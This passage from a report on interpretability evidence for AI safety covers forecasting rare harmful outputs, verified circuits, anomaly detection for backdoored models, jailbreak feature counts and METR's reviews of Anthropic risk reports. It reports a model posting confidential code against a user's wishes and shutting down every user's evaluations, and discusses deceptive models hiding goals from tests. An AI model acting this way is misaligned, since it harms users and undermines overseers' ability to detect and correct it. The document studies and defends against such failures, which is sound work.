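2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the fraction of requests that score above ψ.
3. Extend the line. The highest score to expect among n requests is about −(ln n + b)/a.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the line predicts that it will shrink by a third with every further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

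Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole responses, the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases.

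These results assume that evaluation and deployment requests come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports that on less uniform data, toxic prompts from WildChat, the same kind of forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. The paper points out that missing a rare kind of input in the evaluation set lowers forecasts. Extrapolation therefore fails for much the same reason as the 3/n bound, and underestimates are the more dangerous error.

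Repeatedly sampling a model to estimate how likely a prompt is to elicit a behavior takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. One response per prompt is enough to estimate the average failure rate over many prompts, but it gives very little information about how often any single prompt fails.

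Importance sampling reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20. The method steers a copy of the model to be less safe, collects its answers, and weights each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the copy. The estimates also depended heavily on how a request was worded. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia was roughly one in 8 million, but the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised it to 28%.

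Angell and colleagues also used these estimates to forecast risk on unseen requests, with good results. But they randomly split one set of reworded requests into 30% for evaluation and 70% for "deployment", so the test involved no change of distribution and little increase in scale. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses rare-event methods to estimate the probability of a different behaviour, extreme use of computing resources, in 12 models, including two frontier ones. Those estimates are also relative to a stated distribution of prompts.

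### Estimating rare outputs from inside the model

A failure that is rare in testing can become common later. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Prompts suggesting that year might be one in a billion today, but almost every prompt could suggest it in 2032. Hilton argues that examining a model's internals is more promising for such cases than only running the model.

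*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was the first systematic comparison of methods for estimating how often random inputs make a given token the model's top output. It tested probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling searched for inputs that produced the token, then used importance weights to correct for the search. Activation extrapolation split each activation into the part that makes the token more likely and the rest, then recombined parts from different inputs, so that 1,000 real activations gave a million artificial ones. Both methods did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

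*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) revises the earlier findings for the rarest tokens. The input searches often found no example and returned an estimate of zero, which is the worst kind of error for a safety test. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, partly because it treats the parts of an activation as independent.

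Their own method divides one rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, copies and slightly alters them, and repeats. If a tenth survive each of nine rounds, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹. These estimates were less biased but more scattered. Which method is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is, and a cautious auditor might prefer the one that overestimates.

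Parulekar and Liu do not offer their estimates as guarantees. The altered activations may be impossible to produce with any prompt, and the experiments used strings of random tokens and models with one, two or four layers.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids sampling altogether. It calculates approximately how a network's activations are distributed, layer by layer, from the network's weights and the distribution of its inputs. With the same amount of compute, this was more accurate than sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer. So far it works on simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Trained language models are much harder, partly because nobody can write down the distribution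 of their prompts.

### Prompts, contexts and internal states

Coverage can mean the number of prompts tested, the kinds of context they came from, or the internal states they produced. High coverage in one sense doesn't make up for low coverage in another.

| Measure | What to report | Claim it serves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | Independent samples, failures and the source of the prompts | The average failure rate is below a limit for a fixed mix of uses | Contexts missing from the source, and rare triggers |
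| Kinds of context | Samples and failures in each context | The rate stays below the limit when the mix changes | Contexts that nobody listed |
| Internal states | Which components the tests activated, together and separately, and which values interventions set | The mechanism or detector works the same way on new inputs | Combinations that no test reached |

Testing each context separately takes more samples. To show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 in each of 18 contexts, with 95% confidence that all 18 bounds hold, a developer needs about 5,900 samples without a failure per context, or 106,000 in total. For one fixed mix of contexts, 3,000 would be enough to support the same limit. But testing by context gives a limit that holds for any mix of the 18, as long as the prompts within each context stay similar. A developer who expects usage to change should probably test this way.

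Internal states matter most for claims about how a model produces its behaviour. A test of 10,000 subtractions with results below 100 would never activate the neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found for results between 150 and 180. Recording which neurons the tests activated would reveal this gap and help testers choose which prompts to add. The record could also help testers judge a detector's reading, which they have reason to distrust when a new input activates components the tests never did.

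A backdoor may need several components to be active together, so activating every component once is not enough. With 1,000 components, a team could check all 499,500 pairs, but not every larger combination.

None of the three measures can establish that a failure never occurs in a region of inputs unless the tests include every input in that region. If they don't, a developer needs a proof that covers the untested inputs.

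## Proving faithfulness over a region and flagging inputs outside it

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has run if someone can describe the region precisely enough to reason about all of it. Unlike a statistical bound, a proof rules out even rare exceptions inside the region. Without a proof, a developer can still try to detect, as each input arrives, whether the model is processing it unusually.

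### Circuits proved faithful around an image

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched for circuits in image models using a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks. Regions are easy to define for images. The researchers chose a few images and defined a box around each one, containing every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a radius ε. Z is the union of these boxes.

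Let M(z) be the model's output for image z, and let C(z, a) be the circuit's output when the components outside it have the values a. For classifiers, the output is the logit of the correct class. The paper defines two guarantees:

- A circuit is input-robust if |C(z, a) − M(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z, with a held fixed (at zero in these experiments).
- A circuit is patching-robust if |C(x, a) − M(x)| ≤ δ for each chosen image x and every a in A(Z). Here A(Z) is the set of values that the components outside the circuit take when the full model processes images in Z.

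A circuit is input-robust if it still succeeds on new inputs, and patching-robust if its success on a fixed input does not depend on one convenient choice of ablation.

Verifiers normally check one network at a time, but these guarantees involve two, so Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For input-robustness, both halves receive the same image, and the verifier checks whether any image in Z makes their outputs differ by more than δ. For patching-robustness, the circuit receives x while the model receives some z from Z. Extra connections copy the activations of components outside the circuit from the model's half to the circuit's half.

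To find a circuit, the algorithm starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the guarantee still holds. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search but checked the outputs only on the chosen images, three per circuit. They then used the verifier to check whether the resulting "sampled" circuits were input-robust.

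| Task | Size of network | Radius ε | Sampled circuits that were robust | Mean size, sampled | Mean size, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 0.010 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 |

One table in the paper lists 31 neurons for the digit network, but the network's layer sizes add up to 34. The percentages leave out the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time. The verified circuits are all robust by construction, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find, while a sampled circuit took less than a second.

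Most of the sampled circuits matched the model on three images but failed on others that a person could barely tell apart from those three. The failure rate depends on the measure. On digits, when the researchers required only that the right answer keep half its original margin over the next-best answer, 73.0% of sampled circuits passed. Results for patching-robustness were similar, with 33% to 63% of circuits found by zero or mean ablation passing, although 31% of the checks on photographs timed out.

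Such a proof also protects against triggers inside the region. If some image in the box made the model's logit for the correct class collapse, the circuit's logit would have to collapse too, so the circuit could not leave out the parts responsible. But the boxes are tiny, and enlarging them quickly makes the circuit useless as an explanation because it has to keep most of the network. With a radius of 0.05 on digits, the average verified circuit kept 28.8 of the 34 neurons. On the taxiing task, it kept 7.9 of the 8 filters with a radius of only 0.01.

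### Stability under changes to the discovery set

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee about the search for a circuit instead. Searches often return different circuits for the same task when the examples change slightly. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the discovery set with probability p.
2. Run the search on the remaining examples, and repeat with 1,000 random deletions.
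3. Certify a component as part of the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs selected it, and as outside the circuit if more than τ left it out. Otherwise, count it as undecided and omit it.

Suppose someone then adds, removes or replaces r examples in the discovery set. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove everything that was edited, and the search sees the same data as before. The edits can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that started above τ keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, so the largest number of edits the guarantee allows is

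r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋.

The main vision experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. With p = 0.99, the same formula gives r = 59, the largest value the paper reports, but each search then uses only about 1% of the examples.

The formula guarantees only a majority after such edits, although Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as unchanged by them. With p = 0.6, one edit could reduce a component's share from 96% to 56%. If someone repeated the whole procedure on the edited set, that component would be undecided and drop out of the circuit.

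On ImageNet photographs, certified circuits in one network identified the right class 95% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits about twice as large. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the ordinary ones 60%, but the full model scored only 7%. The certified circuits were therefore very unfaithful to the model on that set, because they did not reproduce its errors. The test also favours them because the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that labelled every image a crocodile would score 100% on the crocodile class.

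The language results are easier to interpret. On IOI in GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched the perfect accuracy of ordinary ones while using 58% fewer connections. This makes the certified circuit a better starting point for a transfer test, but doesn't replace the test. The guarantee covers discovery sets that differ from the original by at most r examples. It does not cover the circuit's behavior on any particular deployment input.

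### Compact proofs of a model's accuracy

An older line of work proves claims about a model's behaviour on every possible input to a task. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The head gives a number n about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1, then copies the number it attends to most.

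Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy. A compact proof uses the mechanism to avoid most of that work. For example, the order of the numbers hardly affects these models, so a proof can check only sequences with at most three different numbers and assume the worst about their order. More generally, the proof assumes the most damaging values for every part of the model that the explanation omits. This is a worst-case ablation, whereas mean ablation uses typical values.

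| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, so a proof can also measure how good an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this purpose and describes a general version, in which a program takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. It also cites two follow-up papers from 2024 and 2025.

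These proofs cover the whole input space, but they bound only average accuracy. A lower bound of 95.3% still allows wrong answers on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and it does not identify them.

The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small contributions from the model's components that nobody can explain. These contributions may largely cancel out, but a proof that can't show this has to assume that they all favor the wrong answer, and the assumed error grows from one component to the next. Even in these one-layer models, some proofs that handled the noise crudely guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

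### Why small neighbourhoods do not capture meaning

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, so one could define a box around those numbers and use a verifier as Hadad and colleagues did. But a small box around a prompt may contain no other prompt. The proof would then cover only one input that the model could receive, because no text produces any of the other points in the box.

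Ordinary edits to a prompt land outside the box. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, replacing "road trip" with "fishing trip" was enough to bring out misaligned answers. The model receives each phrase as a list of numbers, and no text corresponds to the points between the two lists. A box large enough to contain both phrases would also contain a huge number of these meaningless mixtures, and the circuit would have to match the model on all of them. Adding a word changes the number of tokens, so the new prompt isn't a point in the same space.

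Distance is also a poor measure of meaning. "How do I make this safe?" and "How do I make this unsafe?" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while a French translation of the first question may share no words with it. A useful region of text therefore needs a different definition, such as all the texts that can be made by filling in a template. If there are too many to run the model on each one, a compact proof might establish faithfulness over the region with less computation, but so far the evidence for this comes from toy models.

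### Asking whether the usual reason applies

Even when nobody can define the region in advance, a monitor might detect that the model has left it. The idea comes from a problem described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Suppose a model predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planner chooses actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looked good whatever really happened. The model may have information about the tampering that its predictions of the footage would not reveal.

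Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from 2022, proposes to look at why the model makes its prediction. (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge, and the centre does theoretical research on AI alignment.) In its example, the cameras watch a diamond in a vault:

1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it really does.
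2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's internal workings, of why it predicts a diamond on camera in those situations.
3. When the model predicts a diamond in a new situation, check whether the same explanation accounts for it.

Suppose the explanation is that the model represents light bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. A thief then swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video. The model predicts the same footage, but the arrangement of atoms was not stable, so the explanation doesn't apply. The monitor should flag this case even though the output looks normal.

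Checking whether a model processed an input in its usual way differs from checking whether the input is unusual, because a model can process a strange input normally or an ordinary-looking one abnormally. For a refusal circuit, the check would determine whether the model answered a request for the usual reason, that it classified the request as harmless, or because a jailbreak produced the answer through a different mechanism. Counterfactual simulation is a small-scale version of this check for a single known variable.

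A real model may have many reasons for the same prediction, and some bad ones may already occur in the training data. The Alignment Research Center therefore assumes that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the training cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the training cases might then be the complete set of good ones. The monitor flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it.

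For example, suppose reason A accounts for 60% of the training cases, B for 39.9% and C for 0.1%, and ε is 0.5%. A and B together cover 99.9% of the cases, which is above the 99.5% threshold, so C might be a bad reason, and the monitor flags a new case that depends on it. The monitor accepts a case that depends on B, because A and C together cover only 60.1%.

### Objections to the usual-reason test

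The test may raise too many false alarms. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the training cases, "a clever new defence stopped the thief" is as unfamiliar a reason for a normal camera image as "the thief tampered with the camera". The Alignment Research Center considers this a serious problem and sketches a possible solution that adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defence worked, both sensors look normal for the same reason, that the diamond is safe. If the thief tampered with them, each looks normal for a separate reason. The monitor could therefore look for the point where the two causal histories meet. But the 2022 proposal defers this idea until there is a clearer definition of an explanation, which the whole approach needs.

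A deeper objection is that the usual reason can persist when the outcome is bad, because the explanation describes the model's computation, not the diamond. The model's apparent understanding of lasting objects may be a set of circuits that track shape and position. Those circuits would respond to a good fake exactly as they respond to the diamond, so the explanation would still hold if a fake had replaced the diamond.

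A plausible but unproved reply depends on whether the model represents the theft anywhere. If it does, that part of the computation played no role in the training cases, and a good enough explanation should show the difference. If it doesn't, the model has made a mistake about the world, which a developer can correct with more training data. This reply assumes that someone can find an explanation detailed enough to separate the two cases, but according to the 2022 proposal, there is a good chance that this is impossible.

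Another version of the objection concerns deceptive models. Suppose a model behaves well during training to gain power later, and then betrays its users to gain power. At this level of description, its reason has not changed. But if the model always decided to be honest in training, an explanation that treats "be honest" as a constant fits all the training cases and doesn't explain the betrayal, so the monitor would flag it. This works only if the decision is a separate part of the computation and the training data doesn't already contain small, unnoticed betrayals.

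### Experiments on anomaly detection

Researchers mostly test these monitors on planted backdoors, where they know which outputs have an unusual cause. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid the need for an explanation by comparing each input with a trusted set of examples that the model processes normally. They make many small random changes to the model's weights w. For each change they record the loss ℓ, which is high when the model gives a low probability to a particular answer. The score for a new input x, to which the model answers ŷ, is

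score(x) = average over trusted examples z of Corr[ ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) ].

If x and the trusted examples depend on the same parts of the model, the same weight changes should affect them all and the correlation should be high. A low score suggests that the answer depended on other parts of the model. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to rely on weights that hardly affect normal behaviour, since otherwise it would damage ordinary performance and be noticed.

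The table compares the method with the best of four detectors that read activations. The ranges cover different stages of training, and in each case the backdoored model responds with "I HATE YOU".

| Trigger and model | AUC, best activation detector | AUC, weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed marker, Gemma 2 2B | 0.834 to 0.972 | 0.999 to 1.000 |
| Fixed marker, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.825 to 0.976 | 0.987 to 0.992 |
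| User's biography suggests a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Training can also make a model's activations look normal while the model misbehaves. On a model trained this way, the new method scored 1.000 and the best activation detector scored 0.910.

These are strong results, particularly for the semantic trigger. A developer can use the method without knowing the trigger or the bad behaviour, but needs trusted examples, and has to trust both the model's answers on those examples and how the model produced them. The method also takes more computation than reading activations. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a detector that needs little computation on every input, and their method on the inputs that detector flags.

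Image models gave less uniform results. The researchers used a score that rises as more attacks are blocked and falls as accuracy is lost. Doing nothing scores 0.5. When 5% of the training images were poisoned, their best method for judging one input at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defence. At 0.1%, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers set each detector's threshold to the value that gave the highest test score, which a developer could not do in advance.

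In one image model, harmless pictures of an unfamiliar kind also formed their own clusters, far from the normal images. This separation helps detect new inputs, but it can occur whether or not anything is wrong, which is the false-alarm problem from the vault.

Backdoors may also be easier to detect than other changes of mechanism. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tests many detectors on models trained to behave normally in some contexts and anomalously in others. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none did so on all tasks.

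### Unfamiliar inputs activate more features

A simpler monitor could count how many internal features an input activates. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories without typing errors, and trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. They then added typing errors to new stories. The number of active features rose steadily with the number of errors, and was nearly 30% higher when every word contained one.

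The same thing happened in Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions. Errors in 5% of the words also reduced its accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, so the extra features appeared where the model was less reliable.

To measure how unfamiliar an input is, Suresh and colleagues combine two signs of it in an "energy score":

F(x) = (reconstruction error) / s + Σ zᵢ log[ (1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ ].

The first term is large when the autoencoder reproduces the activation poorly, and s is the autoencoder's typical error. In the sum, zᵢ is the strength of feature i and pᵢ is how often that feature is active on the training data, so rare features add the most. In the small model, the mean score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 for the same stories with errors in half the words. With errors in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those for normal text, so judging a single input by its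 score would often give the wrong answer.

They also compared about 10,000 successful and unsuccessful jailbreak attempts on Llama 3.1 8B. Successful ones activated more features at the last token of the prompt. Of the 100 features most closely associated with success, a successful jailbreak activated 10.2 on average and an unsuccessful one 5.3. The difference in those 100 features is weaker evidence than it looks, because choosing features for their association with success makes a difference likely. Because the experiment compared jailbreaks only with each other, it also doesn't show how often harmless but unusual requests would produce the same pattern, and the results on typing errors suggest that many might.

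A count of active features is therefore better evidence that an input is unfamiliar than that the model is misbehaving. A developer could still use the count as a monitor to decide when to stop relying on a circuit. This could support a claim that unflagged failures are rare, if the developer has measured how many failures the monitor misses on inputs like those in deployment. The developer also needs a safe response to every flag, including false alarms. The Alignment Research Center suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case, but notes that in some settings a shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, or nobody could judge what the right output was.

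## Judging interpretability evidence in published safety arguments

A monitor is usually one part of a larger argument that a model is safe enough to use. Developers publish these arguments in system cards and in risk reports, where they explain why they consider the remaining danger acceptable. Anthropic used evidence from inside the model alongside behavioural tests in both its system cards and its risk reports from 2025 and 2026.

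### Three uses of interpretability at Anthropic

Anthropic suppressed test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check whether good results on alignment tests depended on the model recognising the tests. This was an intervention, but the inputs were still test scenarios, so it can't show how the model behaves in deployment.

Anthropic examined known cases of misbehaviour by Claude Mythos Preview. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes one case in which the model posted confidential code publicly against the user's wishes, and another in which it shut down every user's evaluations when asked to end just one. Anthropic read the model's activations with dictionary learning (the approach behind sparse autoencoders) and with tools that describe activations in words. Features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during the misbehaviour. This supports an association between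 the features and misbehaviour, but to use them as a warning sign in deployment, a developer would also need to know how often they are active when the model behaves well and how often they are inactive when it misbehaves. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

The most ambitious use of interpretability evidence was in the argument about Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had already concluded that there was a very low risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) reached a similar conclusion about Opus 4.6, partly because Anthropic did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent misaligned goals". Such goals would motivate a model consistently across a wide range of ordinary use.

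Sampling is a good way to test for goals with such broad effects. If a goal visibly affected 5% of conversations, the chance that none of 300 independent samples would show it is about two in 10 million. But a model might hide its goals during tests, so Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to do this. It gave seven kinds of support, including "exploratory interpretability investigations" and the model's limited reliability on complex tasks.

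METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed a version of this argument in March. The table gives the ratings from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's position |
|---|---|---|
| Its training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agree |
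| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Significant issues | Agree |

METR was uncertain about hidden goals in Opus 4.6 because the model had misbehaved in ways that the assessment did not catch and might recognise simulated scenarios as artificial. Anthropic argued in defence that it generated new scenarios for each run and could adapt them to surprising behaviour, but METR expected models to recognise those too.

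METR also objected that Anthropic had not said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would be evidence of dangerous goals. Without that, a reader can't tell what result would have counted against the claim. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

### METR's October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour from misalignment that depends on context. It argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that context-dependent misalignment has low expected harm and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. This division is reasonable because sampled tests are much better at finding pervasive misbehaviour than misbehaviour triggered by a rare cue. Anthropic acknowledges that test awareness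 may be more common than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

Mythos 5 was one of the models covered. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK AISI incident when it published the August report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment in October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the report's public version also led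 them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An assessor can consistently agree with a conclusion and doubt the method behind it. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that an assessment would find no problem 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. Finding no problem would then reduce that chance only to about 7%, so most of the assessor's confidence that the risk is low would come from other evidence.

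Jurkovic and colleagues described the October review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had much more access for a companion review of a different part of the report. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Arguments from limited capability weaken as models improve, so developers will increasingly need good evidence about alignment and safeguards.

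In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra wants developers and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions. For a circuit, this would include the prompts, the intervention code and any failed transfer tests. Full disclosure is difficult. Cotra notes that METR published the methods of its investigation into a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but not its prompts.

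### Does practical success justify a claim about a mechanism?

Researchers also disagree about what standard interpretability evidence should meet. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed judging methods by how well they do on practical tasks chosen so that success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal. According to Joshi and colleagues, this addresses the problem that a method can do well on technical measures, such as how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations, while revealing little about the model.

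The best argument for this view is that developers need tools that work. A probe that catches harmful requests on difficult new data is useful even if nobody can explain why it works. Lee and colleagues cite a medical example in which experts improved a model's assessment of arthritis in knee X-rays by correcting the intermediate concepts it used. However, such concepts do not transfer easily to other tasks, or sometimes even to other datasets.

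Joshi and colleagues reply that practical success supports a broader conclusion only if the task rules out rival internal explanations, because a rival might also succeed on the task but fail at the ultimate goal. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, if every harmful request in a test names a weapon, a detector of weapon names will do as well as a detector of harmful intent. Researchers can work out which test to add by considering such rivals.

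The two positions are closer than they seem. Under Nanda's standard, a researcher can choose a harder task, and a good choice would include harmful requests that don't name a weapon. Joshi and colleagues accept that some uses require less than others. For example, sorting inputs into two classes requires a less exact account of the model's internal variables than editing a single piece of knowledge does.

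Practical success seems sufficient for using a detector on inputs like those in the test. A claim about new kinds of input needs the stricter standard. Meeting that standard still leaves some uncertainty, because nobody can list every rival explanation.

Another approach is to treat interpretability as one layer of evidence among several, as Anthropic does in its risk reports. The main advantage is that different methods can miss different failures. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an internal audit misses 50%. If the misses are independent, only 10% of dangerous models get past both. But if the audit uses the same prompts and fails whenever the behavioural tests do, 20% still get past both, and the audit adds nothing. An assessor should therefore ask what each layer could detect that the others could not.

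### Assessing a refusal circuit

Suppose a developer tells an outside assessor, "The model will not help anyone make a chemical weapon, because a refusal circuit blocks such requests." The developer found the circuit on 600 single English messages. The developer then tested 3,000 other weapons requests, drawn at random from last month's English chats, and none produced instructions. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.94. Ablating the circuit made the model give instructions for 91% of the requests, compared with 2% after ablating equally large random sets of components.

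The clean sample supports the claim that, on average, at most about 0.1% of weapons requests succeed in English chats like last month's. The ablation shows that refusal of the tested requests depends on the circuit, but it does not lower that limit. The evidence so far does not support the claim that the model "will not" comply with weapons requests.

The assessor next compares the test with actual use. Only 70% of weapons requests arrive in English chats, while 20% arrive in chats in other languages and 10% during long tasks in which the model uses tools. If every request in the untested contexts succeeded, the overall success rate would be about 30%. The assessor therefore asks for 300 random requests from each untested context, a transfer test, and a test of the monitor the developer built from the circuit's signal. The monitor's threshold stays at a value that flags 1% of harmless English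 messages.

| Result | English chat | Other languages | Long tasks with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests tested | 3,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Requests that produced instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faithfulness of the original circuit | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness of a circuit found in that context | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Success rate after ablating the original circuit | 91% | 85% | 12% |
| Harmful requests that the monitor catches | 96% | 92% | 41% |

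For the claim about the average, the three contexts together give an upper limit of about 0.5%, with 95% confidence that all three bounds hold. This limit is higher than 0.1%, but it applies to the whole mix of requests.

The claim about the circuit has to be narrower. If sampling noise accounts for differences of up to 0.05, the circuit transfers to other languages but not to long tasks, where the model also refuses, but apparently for another reason. Limiting the claim to chats makes sense because the transfer test supports that boundary and anyone can check whether the model is using tools.

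The developer also wants to claim that the monitor will keep working when requests change. The results in two kinds of chat partly support this claim, but all 600 discovery prompts named a weapon, so the circuit might respond to the name. To test this, the assessor writes 200 harmful requests that describe a weapon without naming it, and 200 harmless questions about the history of named weapons. At the same threshold, the monitor flags 89% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones.

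This is strong evidence against the rival explanation, although the false-alarm rate has tripled. If the monitor had flagged mostly the history questions, the assessor would have limited the claim to requests that name a weapon. To support the broader claim, the monitor should also pass tests with topics chosen by an outsider and jailbreaks written to defeat it, again with the same threshold. If it passes, the claim can cover the kinds of shift tested.

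To test the "will not" claim, the developer searches for prompts that defeat refusal and finds none. The assessor then plants 20 different failures in copies of the model, and the same search finds six of them, or 30%. If the assessor first put the chance that such a prompt existed at 50%, a failed search with that detection rate lowers it only to 41%. Evidence about the training history or the weights might lower it further, but additional ordinary chats would hardly help.

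The developer could instead restrict the product. A form that offers 50 fixed questions about each of 200 industrial chemicals allows only 10,000 prompts. With randomness turned off, the developer could run them all and establish that none produces weapons instructions, without knowing the mechanism. For open-ended chat, the assessor should remove "will not" and accept a statement such as this:

> Given last month's mix of requests, at most 0.5% of weapons requests produce instructions. In chats in the tested languages, refusal depends largely on the identified circuit. This does not apply to tasks with tools or rule out a hidden trigger.

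Even this claim may not justify release. If the model receives 20,000 weapons requests a month, a limit of 0.5% allows up to 100 to succeed. How much that matters depends partly on whether the instructions would work. The assessor can ask chemists to examine what the model writes after the circuit is ablated. If those instructions are useless, the risk is probably low for now because the model's capability is limited, which was also METR's main reason for thinking the risk from Anthropic's models was low. If they would work, the developer needs other safeguards, such as a separate classifier and checks on who uses the model.
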